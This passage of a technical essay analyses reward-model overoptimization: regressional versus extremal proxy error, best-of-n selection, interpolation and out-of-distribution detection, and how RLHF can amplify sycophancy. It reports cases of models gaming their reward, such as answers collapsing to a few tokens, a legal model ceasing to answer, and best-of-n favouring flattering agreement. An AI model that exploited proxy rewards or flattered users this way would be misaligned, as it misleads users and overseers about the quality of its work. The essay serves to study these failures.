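Gao and colleagues link their coefficients to Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. If the error were independent normal noise, V would rise k times as fast as the proxy, where k is the reliability. Since the proxy rises roughly in proportion to d, V would too, but less steeply. They therefore interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as regressional error.

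They attribute β mostly to extremal error, because optimization produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They expect causal errors to look much like regressional ones in these curves, and consider their models too weak for adversarial strategies.

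In the worked case, suppose the proxy rises by 1.4 for each unit of d. V peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5. The proxy is 3.5 there, so the error is 2.25. The regressional part of the error is (1.4 − 1) · 2.5 = 1.0, and the extremal part is the remaining 1.25. At n = 10, the regressional part is 0.47 and the extremal part is 0.28. The extremal part becomes the larger of the two once n passes about 150.

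This division is less certain for α than the arithmetic suggests, because the proxy's slope depends on the scale of its scores. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy's scores to predict the gold model's preferences as well as possible. This shrinks a noisy proxy's scores, much as the correction for the optimizer's curse does, so it probably removes some of the regressional gap before anyone measures it.

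The evidence about β is stronger, since independent normal noise cannot make V fall. But several other things could bend the curve:

- **Heavy-tailed noise.** Independent heavy-tailed errors can also make V rise and then fall, though the mostly light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured make this less likely.
- **Errors that depend on quality.** In the model by Yano and colleagues, the more variable scores of wrong answers eventually bring accuracy down, although nothing changes outside the observed cases.
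- **Misleading features within the data.** Rafailov and colleagues list spurious correlations as an explanation separate from unfamiliar answers. A proxy may reward length because it usually accompanies quality, although some long answers in the data are poor.

The fall in β for larger proxies is consistent with each of these explanations, because a better reward model should make fewer errors of every kind.

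The source of the comparisons also matters. They came from the language model's own answers, and best-of-n samples from the same model, so it can find rare answers but not new kinds of answer. The 90,000 training comparisons contain at most 180,000 answers. About 130 of these would be as extreme as a typical winner at n = 1,400, but only three as extreme as a winner at n = 60,000. Best-of-n can thus stay within the base distribution and still reach cases for which there is hardly any data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly attributes the decline under best-of-n to atypical answers that score well through spurious correlations. Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the language model and can make it write answers it would almost never have written before.

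Not every imperfect proxy produces a hump. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount but still ranks the answers perfectly, so V never falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible courses for V: rising steadily, rising and then falling, falling and then rising, or falling from the start. A positive α and β can describe only the second of these, the hump.

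### What a synthetic gold model leaves out

Gao and colleagues measured how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but the gold model may itself depart from what people want. In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole. The gold model scored that answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so a worse answer counted as a gain in V. People also make mistakes when they label answers. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned to appear to grasp a ball because that satisfied the people judging it.

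The proxies also had the same architecture as the gold model and learned from its labels. If both overrate the same answers, their shared error counts as part of V and does not appear in the measured gap, so the experiment probably understates overoptimization against human preferences. Lambert describes an earlier experiment that used no synthetic gold model. The researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score no longer carried over to the other model's score. Splitting the data reveals errors specific to one half but not errors common to both.

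Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give a recent example of how much results depend on the gold model. They trained language models to write stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that read two stories and picked the better one. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes. It agreed with such votes on 79% of new pairs of stories.

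Some of the judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, the models trained with the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. One model trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. At that point in training, a model trained with a judge that had received no special training was rated 542.

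A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is thus a poor guide to how it will perform under optimization. The analysis by Yano and colleagues suggests one reason, at least for best-of-n with right and wrong answers. A test on pairs measures how often a right answer outscores a wrong one, and going from n = 1 to n = 2 helps if this happens more than half the time. The result for large n depends on the highest scores, which have little effect on such a test.

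Raychev and colleagues also give reasons to distrust their own gold ratings. When they showed a different large model 80 pairs of stories from the best stages of training, it chose the story from the immediate-answer runs in only 42, which is close to chance. In one of those runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A reader would probably consider that a defect, but the gold model's ratings were near their highest.

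### Learned judges and exact checkers

This difficulty doesn't arise with computer programs, because running a program shows whether it works. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) set 60 small tasks, each of which was to reproduce a hidden sequence of four operations, such as doubling or squaring a number. V was the share of eight test cases that a candidate program got right. They compared two selectors. One ran every candidate. The other was a simple learned verifier, trained on 1,000 scored programs for each task, whose only inputs were a program's length and the operations it contained, including their order.

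With n = 1, both selectors averaged 0.079. With n = 2,048, the exact checker reached 0.831. The programs chosen by the learned verifier were best at about n = 512, and their average had fallen to 0.104 by n = 2,048, even though the verifier's scores kept rising. The candidates came from the same source in both cases, so the learned verifier's errors must have caused the difference. Because 0.104 is slightly above 0.079, the fall alone does not rule out independent heavy-tailed errors. However, this verifier gave the same program the same score every time, so its errors were not random noise.

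A larger version of the experiment, with about ten billion possible programs, did not reproduce the collapse. A simple verifier levelled off at about 0.19, and a stronger one was still improving at n = 4,096, where it reached 0.357. But as n grew, the stronger verifier's result shrank as a share of the exact checker's, down to 59%. Selecting with a good learned proxy can therefore lose much of the benefit of additional search without making the result worse, at least up to this n.

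Reddy M and Karmakar also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning to solve programming problems. In one run, the reward came from a simple learned model that never changed. Its scores rose from 0.44 to 0.62, while the results on real tests peaked at 0.62 and then dropped to 0.06, as the answers shrank to about 17 tokens. In another run, they executed 10% of the new answers every 25 steps and used the results to update the same kind of reward model. That run ended at 0.40.

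The comparison supports the extremal interpretation of β, because the two reward models were of the same type and differed only in whether they received labels for the answers that optimization had produced. Gao and colleagues likewise expected relabeling to help with the error behind β but not with regressional error. However, there was only one run of each kind, and some of the decline may not come from the proxy, since a run rewarded directly by the real tests also fell from a peak of 0.69 to 0.46.

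V does not always rise before the damage begins. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a handwritten proxy that counted citations, legal jargon and words. The proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward, which was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, stayed close to zero.

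The average true reward stayed roughly flat even though the model stopped answering most questions. Before training, it answered 90% of the questions and got 50% of all questions right, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards it answered 11% and got 7% of all questions right, for an average of about 0.03. The proxy rewarded longer responses up to about 308 words, but the model could write only 256 tokens, so long arguments left no room for the answer at the end. This resembles the website in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the attributes in the proxy crowd out the ones it omits. Sahoo and Shenk have not yet established whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer, which they could test by raising the trained model's token limit.

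## What does it mean to stay within the training distribution?

Garrabrant's remedy and its stricter version both require an optimizer to choose among cases like those in the training distribution. There are at least four ways to decide whether a new case is like the training cases, and they can give opposite answers.

### Support, hull, density and coverage

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes it can produce. The convex hull of a data set is the set of all weighted averages of its points, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For points on a line, it is the interval from the lowest to the highest. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Textbooks usually define interpolation as estimating a value inside the hull and extrapolation as estimating one outside it. A density test is stricter than a support test because similar cases must be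 common, not merely possible. Coverage applies to the optimizer's choices as a whole and requires that no outcome becomes much more likely than it was before optimization.

Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, mentions a data set on which these tests disagree: the positions of the world's mobile phones in three-dimensional space. If we treat the Earth as a smooth ball with every phone on its surface, its center is an average of phones on opposite sides, so it lies inside the hull, although no phone is ever there. A new phone in Tokyo lies outside the hull of the recorded ones, because averages of different points on a sphere always fall below the surface.

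| Position | In the support | In the hull of recorded phones | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phone in central Tokyo | Yes | No | Yes |
| New phone at the South Pole | Yes | No | No |
| Center of the Earth | No | Yes | No |

About one person in 200 lives in Greater Tokyo. Moving every phone there would keep them all in a region of high density, but a phone would be about 200 times as likely to be in that region as before, so the move would fail a test of coverage.

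Coverage matters because it limits the average error. Suppose optimization turns the base distribution Q into P, and no outcome becomes more than C times as likely, so that P(x) ≤ C · Q(x) for every x. Then

average of |X| under P ≤ C · (average of |X| under Q).

For best-of-n, C equals n, because the density nqⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n. Suppose a proxy scores every answer correctly except one in 1,000, which it overrates by 10 points, enough to make that answer win whenever it is among the candidates. The average error is 0.01 for a random answer and about 0.95 for the best of 100, close to the limit of 100 × 0.01 = 1. All these answers are in the support of the base distribution, so staying within the support does not by itself keep the error small.

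Data may also not vary at all in some direction. Phone records from ground level contain no information about altitude, so a phone on an aircraft is neither between the recorded positions nor further along the surface. Ord calls estimation in such a direction "hyperpolation". It sometimes succeeds when a simple larger pattern explains the data, but Ord expects it to be harder for learned models than ordinary extrapolation.

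### Which distribution?

For a language model, the training distribution could mean the answers developers used to train the reward model, or the answers the initial model writes. These may differ, because developers can collect comparisons of answers written by other models or by people. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, point out that a model kept close to its initial version may therefore miss good answers that the reward model could score reliably. A third possibility is the answers the model writes as training changes it or, for an agent, the situations its actions lead to.

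Optimization moves this third distribution away from the other two. Suppose one in 1,000 initial answers has a feature that the reward model overrates, and each round of training doubles the odds that an answer has it. After 10 rounds, about half of all answers have the feature, and after 20 rounds, 99.9% do. A reward model fitted to 1,000 initial answers would have had about one example of the feature in its training data.

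Dai and colleagues measured such a shift. They collected the responses that a language model wrote during reinforcement learning and called a response unsupported if a model of the reward data gave no probability to at least one of its tokens at that position. They paired each response with the initial model's response to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and a gold model scored the same one higher. The two agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on. Part of the gap may therefore come from selection rather than unfamiliarity, since longer training selects more strongly for responses that the proxy overrates.

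Under this definition, long answers easily leave the training distribution. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, 39% of 500-token answers contain at least one such token. An agent that takes many steps has the same problem, and one unusual step can lead to a situation where the next is unusual too. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) adds that a system can change the world its data came from. For example, a recommendation system changes what its users do, so its old data may stop describing them even if the system stays the same.

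### When interpolation protects

Staying near the data does protect an optimizer if the proxy is exact on the data and neither the proxy nor the goal changes too quickly. Suppose U = V at every data point, and moving a distance h changes each of them by at most Lh. At a distance h from the nearest data point, both have moved by at most Lh from the same value, so

|X| = |U − V| ≤ 2Lh.

This limit applies to every case and not just on average, so harder selection cannot get around it. Suppose |X| ≤ ε for all permitted options. Let a be the option with the highest proxy and b the one that is truly best. Then

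V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

However hard the optimizer searches, it loses at most 2ε compared with the best permitted option.

The amount of data this takes grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. Filling a unit cube at a spacing of 0.1 requires about 10 points along each side, or 100 points in 2 dimensions and 10²⁰ in 20. Even then, the guarantee is weaker in 20 dimensions because the corners of each small cell are further from its center, which raises the largest h from about 0.07 to about 0.22.

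A goal that curves gently needs less data for the same accuracy. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) notes that if a straight line joins two exact data points a distance h apart, the error between them is at most h²/8 times the largest second derivative of the goal. Bringing the error below ε in d dimensions takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) flat pieces. For ε = 0.01, that is 100 pieces in 2 dimensions and 10²⁰ in 20, so smoothness reduces the error, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially with dimension. Trained networks also fell short of the best possible fit in the paper's one-dimensional test, where their largest errors were 1.3 to 14.9 times the minimum for the same number of pieces.

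The bound also requires the proxy to change no faster than L, which training does not ensure. *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning via Optimal Approximation* (2024) proves that a network can approximate a goal without changing more abruptly than the goal does, but its construction may use up to 18d(n + 1)^d parameters, where d is the number of dimensions and a larger n gives a finer approximation. With n = 9, this upper limit is 3,600 parameters in 2 dimensions and more than 10²² in 20.

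L for the goal is also usually unknown. In the railway example by Cross and colleagues, changing one switch turns an acceptable setting into a crash, so knowing the neighbouring settings exactly would not have revealed the danger. If the proxy is wrong by up to e at the data points, the bound becomes e + 2Lh, so an error of up to e is possible even in cases identical to the data.

### Does interpolation ever happen in high dimensions?

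Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never lies in the convex hull of the training data. This is partly because a point in the hull cannot be higher or lower than all the data in any coordinate. With 1,000 data points, a new point has a 2 in 1,001 chance of being the highest or lowest in a given coordinate. Over 1,000 independent coordinates, the chance that it is never the highest or lowest is only about 14%. To be in the hull, it must also not be the highest or lowest in any diagonal direction.

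Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, a new point is almost certain to lie outside the convex hull of the data unless the number of data points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 10¹³ for d = 100. They found a similar pattern in real images, using a network that describes each image with 512 numbers and picking some of these numbers at random. With 10 numbers, 90% of test images from the large photo collection ImageNet lay in the hull of the training images. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 only 1%. Because networks classify images outside the hull well, the researchers conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to performance.

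The number of points required depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, even when the data lie near a surface of lower dimension. Images may lie near such a surface, as the phones do, because they vary in only a few meaningful ways. Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this case by testing data from a single winding curve, and found that the number of points required still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve passed through.

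In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) answers that one should first find the coordinates of the surface itself. He took networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs and compressed the 128 activities in their last hidden layer into a few numbers. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve accuracy, and in that compressed space the vast majority of test images lay in the hull. With 16 numbers only about half did, so he could compare images inside the hull with those outside it. Distance from the nearest training image generally predicted mistakes better than hull membership did, and even inside the hull, images far from the training data were more prone to error.

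The two sides hardly disagree about the geometry, and recent work such as *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) still starts from the view that most test points in high dimensions lie outside the hull. But the hull test gives different results in different coordinates. A rule that kept an optimizer inside the hull of raw pixels would exclude almost every new photograph but admit the average of a cat photograph and a dog photograph, which resembles neither. Distance in a good representation seems a better criterion, and it is also the quantity in the smoothness bound.

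### How neural networks behave outside their data

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) states the common view that neural networks generally interpolate very well and almost always fail when they extrapolate. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a short proof that training data alone cannot determine the right answer in regions the data don't cover. Suppose two goals are opposite in a region where the training distribution has zero probability, and agree everywhere else. Any method that learns only from the training data must make the same predictions for both goals, so it is wrong about at least one of them in that region.

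Two goals can also be practically indistinguishable without agreeing exactly. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares x² with 4^(x − 1). These are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ by at most 0.27 in between, but at x = 10 the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. Suppose two candidates differ by about ε on the training range, and there are n observations with normal noise of standard deviation σ. One candidate is the true one, and no test can identify it with a probability above Φ(√n · ε/(2σ)) in both cases, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and n = 100, this limit is 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

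The outcome therefore depends on assumptions built into the network and its inputs. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to predict sin x from x between −π and π. Its average error was 0.3% in that range and 155.9% between π and 3π. An identical network given sin x and cos x as inputs had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. With those inputs, points from both ranges fall on the same circle, so the network is interpolating rather than extrapolating. The two networks were equally accurate on the training range, so no test within that range would have shown which one would do better outside it.

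Many networks use ReLU units, which make their output piecewise linear. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves for a simple kind of ReLU network that predictions outside the data quickly become linear along any direction from the origin. Such a network can extrapolate a goal accurately only if the goal is nearly linear outside the data. Rocha and colleagues fitted networks to x² between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, a ReLU network follows roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network with GELU units, which are common in language models, predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000. A ReLU network can extrapolate |x| almost perfectly, because |x| consists of two straight lines whose only corner lies inside the data. A proxy that extrapolates linearly would repeat the sugar example, where the fitted line kept rising after the true benefit had started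 to fall.

With high-dimensional inputs, predictions often drift toward a constant instead as the inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, which tested image and text models on eight data sets. The constant was usually close to the best prediction possible without the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed terms dominated the output. Rocha and colleagues think both findings are correct. Predictions can grow without limit in networks with few inputs and unrestricted outputs, but normalization layers and outputs restricted to probabilities prevent this.

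If reward models also drift toward a constant, a typical unfamiliar answer will get a mediocre score, and an optimizer will not favor it. But an optimizer selects the highest-scoring answers, not typical ones. Kang and colleagues found that predictions on adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network, did not drift toward a constant. Searching for high scores is more like searching for adversarial inputs than like sampling at random.

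Performance can also decline unevenly. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), a network trained on handwritten digits recognized printed digits fairly well, except for 6, 7 and 9. Good performance on a few departures from the training data is therefore weak evidence about performance on other departures of similar size.

### How well can departures be detected?

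Keeping an optimizer near the training data requires a way to detect when it has moved away. Researchers usually rate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random case from outside the training distribution as more unusual than a random case from inside it. Random guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%.

Inputs far outside the training distribution are easier to detect than those just outside it. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) lists results for nine detectors with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. They scored 94% to 99% on iNaturalist's nature photographs, but only 72% to 81% on a set chosen to resemble ImageNet closely. The best method in *DUO* (2026) averaged 83.5% on pairs of similar datasets of small images. An optimizer that gradually moves away from its training data will reach these harder-to-detect inputs first.

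Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that choosing a different detector would not fix the problem. They trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal features to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, where chance is 50%, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. For larger networks, they trained a classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder sets, so better distance measures alone would not be enough. Detectors that rely on the network's uncertainty can also fail, because the network can be uncertain about an ambiguous familiar image and confident about an unfamiliar one.

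How well a detector works also depends on how an input differs from the training data. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), a method based on the nearest training examples scored 83.7% on ink marks that looked similar to the part of the image the classifier relied on, but 62.1% on marks that looked different. Distance-based measures can also raise false alarms. In one of Rocha and colleagues' tests, someone who had found the exact rule behind the data could answer 56.3% of distant queries with certainty, yet these measures ranked those queries as the most uncertain.

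*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses disagreement among reward models, trained on different parts of the data or from different random starting points, as a sign that a response is unfamiliar. Dai and colleagues warn that all the models may make the same mistake. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compresses responses into a smaller space and flags those far from the initial model's responses. It reports that these outliers match cases of reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward. This method measures distance from the initial model, not from the data used to fit the proxy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends also tracking responses that get an unusually high reward but do poorly on independent checks, which looks for the error itself rather than for unfamiliarity.

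An optimizer can exploit a detector's errors just as it exploits the proxy's. Suppose 1% of candidate answers are unfamiliar and so overrated that any of them would outscore every familiar answer, and a detector removes 95% of these. One candidate in 2,000 is then an overrated answer that the detector missed. The chance that the top-scoring answer is one of these is only 0.5% with 10 candidates, but 39% with 1,000 and more than 99% with 10,000.

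## What can still go wrong inside the training distribution?

If a detector could recognize unfamiliar options perfectly and an optimizer chose only among familiar ones, regressional error would often be much smaller. But some errors affect familiar options as much as unfamiliar ones, and the optimizer can still select the options where those errors are largest.

### How interpolation reduces regressional error

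Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, provides the best case for interpolation. Suppose the proxy U is a line fitted to 100 past cases. Each case has a feature z, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a measurement of the goal V with noise of standard deviation 1. The standard error of the prediction at z, meaning its typical error over repeated samples of data, is

√(1/100 + z²/100).

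The first term comes from error in the line's height and the second from error in its slope. An error in the slope has little effect near the center of the data, but the effect grows further out.

Now suppose V is the same for every z, so any predicted advantage is an error. The fitted line will still slope slightly up or down by chance, so an optimizer that picks the highest prediction will choose one end of its search range.

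| Furthest distance allowed | Standard error there | Average overstatement of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The search favors the least reliable predictions, and restricting it to three standard deviations removes most of the overstatement. If the true relation is curved, as in the sugar example, predictions far from the data are even less accurate than the standard error indicates, so the restriction helps more.

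Searching harder also does little harm inside the permitted range. When the team chose among its thousand programmes, each trial had its own error, so every additional programme was another chance of a lucky result. On a fitted line, all options share the same two errors, one in the height and one in the slope. Once the optimizer has reached the end of the range, considering more options cannot increase the overstatement.

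This protection is weaker when there are many features. Suppose there are 10,000 cases with 100 independent, normally distributed features, the noise is as before, and V is again the same everywhere. Each of the 100 slopes is off by about 0.01. A typical case is about 10 from the center, and its prediction is off by about 0.1. But at the same distance there is a case where all the slope errors add up, and its prediction is 1.0 too high. That case has the same probability density as a typical one, so a density test would not exclude it. Best-of-n would almost never find it, since the highest prediction among 1,000 random cases is only about 0.32 too high. An optimizer that can construct cases could find it directly.

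### Estimation noise and the structural gap

The errors in the fitted line are estimation noise, which comes from a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows. The structural gap is the error that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. For example, if raters score answers too highly for sounding confident, collecting more of their ratings won't remove that bias.

Suppose Var(V) = 1 and the error has two independent, normally distributed parts, with a variance of 0.75 from estimation noise and 0.25 from the structural gap. The reliability k, the share of the proxy's gain that is real, is then 1/(1 + 0.75 + 0.25) = 0.5. A hundredfold increase in data cuts the noise variance to 0.0075 and raises k to about 0.80. The table also gives the averages for the best of 1,000 options:

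| Amount of data | Noise variance | Structural variance | k | Winner's U | Winner's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 times | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 times | 0.0075 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Staying close to the training data doesn't reduce the structural part of the error, because the raters' bias affects their judgments of familiar answers too. Testing on new comparisons doesn't reveal this error if the same kind of rater makes them, because agreement with the raters' bias then counts as accuracy.

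Leaving a feature out of the proxy has a different effect from adding an irrelevant one. Suppose V is the sum of an answer's clarity and its accuracy, which are independent and average zero, and U measures clarity perfectly but ignores accuracy. On average, the clearest of 1,000 answers has an accuracy of zero, so its V equals its U, but selecting by U gains nothing in accuracy. If the two features compete, like revenue and well-being in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example, selecting for one lowers the other.

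Maier and colleagues divide the errors of trained models more finely. Optimization error arises because training stops short of the best possible fit, estimation error because the data are limited, and approximation error because the model cannot represent the right answer. More data reduces estimation error, and a larger model can reduce approximation error. Even if all three were zero, the objective could still differ from what the developers want.

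Approximation error can cause an extremal failure even within the range of the data. In the sugar example, the benefit of s units was V = s − 0.05s². Suppose the data cover every quantity from 0 to 16 evenly. The best straight-line fit is about U = 0.2s + 2.1, so an optimizer that stays within this range chooses 16 units. There V is only 3.2, below the data's average of 3.7 and well below the peak of 5 at 10 units. Quantities near 16 were as common in the data as any others, and unlimited data would give the same line.

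Maier and colleagues argue that developers can never specify human preferences completely, so a proxy that becomes harmful under strong optimization is a plausible default. The first claim is convincing, but the second needs more support. In the table above, the structural gap removes a fifth of the proxy's gain but never makes further selection harmful. Selection can become harmful only if the error has a heavy tail or depends on the goal. Maier and colleagues expect such errors because a proxy leaves so many aspects of behavior unconstrained. They may be right, but as they acknowledge, nobody can verify this in advance.

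### Biased judgments with unlimited data

Raters may also favor answers that agree with the user, which makes language models sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, examine what a reward model would learn from unlimited comparisons if it could represent any pattern of scores. Such a model would have no estimation or approximation error, so any remaining bias must come from the raters.

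If raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it 60% of the time, the reward model must score the agreeing answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher to match that rate under the Bradley–Terry formula. Collecting more of these comparisons makes the estimate of this gap more precise but doesn't remove it.

Shapira and colleagues prove that when preferences vary from pair to pair and the formula fits the raters' choices, agreement gets the higher average score if and only if its average log-odds of winning are positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the correction is unusually good. It wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are 0.9 · 0.41 − 0.1 · 4.6 ≈ −0.09,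 so corrections score slightly higher on average. A few cases in which raters strongly reward accuracy can outweigh a mild general preference for flattery.

### Selection as a shift in distribution

Best-of-n never leaves the support of the base distribution, but it changes how often each kind of answer appears. Let ε be the proxy's mean squared error over the base distribution, and suppose an optimizer keeps the fraction q of options with the highest proxy values. None of them becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so by the same reasoning as for coverage,

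mean squared error among the selected options ≤ ε/q.

If the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.1, the mean squared error ε is 0.01. Among the top thousandth of options, the mean squared error can reach 10, a typical error of about 3.2. This worst case occurs if the proxy is exact for all other options. If the errors are instead independent and normal and Var(V) = 1, the typical error among the top thousandth is only about 0.105. The average error over the base distribution is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to tell which one applies.

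Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.1 among the top thousandth would require ε = 0.00001, a thousandth of its original value. If all of the error is estimation noise, reducing ε that far takes about a thousand times as much data. If part of the error is structural, more data may never reduce ε that far.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a related result for best-of-n. They assume that U and V both lie between 0 and some maximum R, and they compare best-of-n with a better way of answering the same prompt. Let A be the average, over the better method's answers, of how many times as likely each is under that method as under the base model. For large enough n, the expected V of the best-of-n answer falls short of the better method's by at most a constant times

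R · A · log(R/√ε)/n + √(nε).

As n grows, the first term falls because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates, but the second term rises because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as before. The winner's mean squared error can therefore be up to nε.

Huang and colleagues also prove that for any n, there are cases in which the shortfall is about √(nε), apart from logarithmic factors. For example, suppose ε = 0.01 and n = 100. The proxy scores 99% of answers exactly, and these are all equally good. The other 1% are worth one point less but score very slightly higher. The best of 100 is one of these bad answers 63% of the time, so the average loss is 0.63, compared with a bound of 1.

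Choosing n well limits the damage but doesn't remove it. Even with the best n, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only in proportion to the cube root of ε, so ε must fall eightfold to halve it. Huang and colleagues also observed the rise and fall in practice when they used an open reward model to choose among answers to grade-school mathematics problems.

The theorem covers every way of distributing errors with a given mean square, including very unlucky ones, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that using mean squared error may make their bounds too cautious. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question this measure because doubling every proxy score changes the mean squared error but not which candidate is selected. They instead measure how often the proxy and the goal rank two random answers differently, and judge the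 result by its win rate, the chance that the selected answer beats a random answer from the base model. By these standards, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, but the win rate can still collapse when n is too large.

### Extremal failure in rare familiar cases

A proxy can do very well on Sriraman and Block's measure and still fail under strong selection. Suppose it ranks 999 out of 1,000 answers perfectly, but puts the remaining one, which is worse than all the others, at the top. A random pair includes such an answer only about 0.2% of the time, so the proxy is right about 99.8% of pairs. The win rate nevertheless depends heavily on n:

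| n | Chance of selecting a bad answer | Win rate against a random answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | 90% |
| 30 | 3% | 94% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | almost 0% |

This is an extremal failure, even though the bad answers come from the base model and are probably also in the training data. A set of 100,000 comparisons contains up to 200,000 answers, about 200 of them bad. Correcting their scores would raise accuracy on pairs by only 0.2 percentage points, so training provides little pressure to correct them. Ordinary disagreements among raters affect far more pairs than that.

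Shapira and colleagues point out that sycophancy can reverse in the same way. Suppose half of the base model's answers correct the user and score 1, while the other half agree and score 0, except that one in 50 of the agreeing answers is charming enough to score 2. Corrections score much higher on average, so best-of-n selects for them at first, and the chance that the winner agrees with the user falls from 50% at n = 1 to 8% at n = 5. But at n = 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate is a charming agreement, which then wins. By n = 1,000, nearly every winner agrees with the user. A developer who tested the reward model only at small n would conclude that it reduces sycophancy.

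Each reinforcement learning update can shift the distribution of answers further. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the initial model's answers is an inconsistent estimate for the updated model, so even unlimited answers from the initial model would not give the right parameters for the updated one. The sugar data illustrate why. A straight line fitted evenly to quantities from 0 to 16 has a slope of 0.2, but a line fitted only to quantities from 12 to 16, where the optimizer ends up, has a slope of −0.4, which would send the optimizer back toward less sugar.

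The paper's remedy is to refit the reward model during training, giving more weight to the old answers that the updated model is more likely to write. This improved results on summarization and chat tasks. The method requires knowing how likely the initial model was to write each answer. It also needs enough old answers of the relevant kind, because the fit is noisy when it depends on a few heavily weighted examples.

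### Wrong scores on ordinary inputs

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions. They added a user's mistake to each question, either as a tentative suggestion or by having the user challenge a first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. They then applied best-of-n to ordinary answers from a language model. As n grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where endorsement had scored higher and decreased on the others.

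People say such things to chatbots every day, so the failures don't require unusual inputs. The experiment shows that a reward model can be biased in opposite directions on similar prompts, which an average over all prompts would partly hide. It doesn't establish how much of the bias comes from raters and how much from limited data or limited models.

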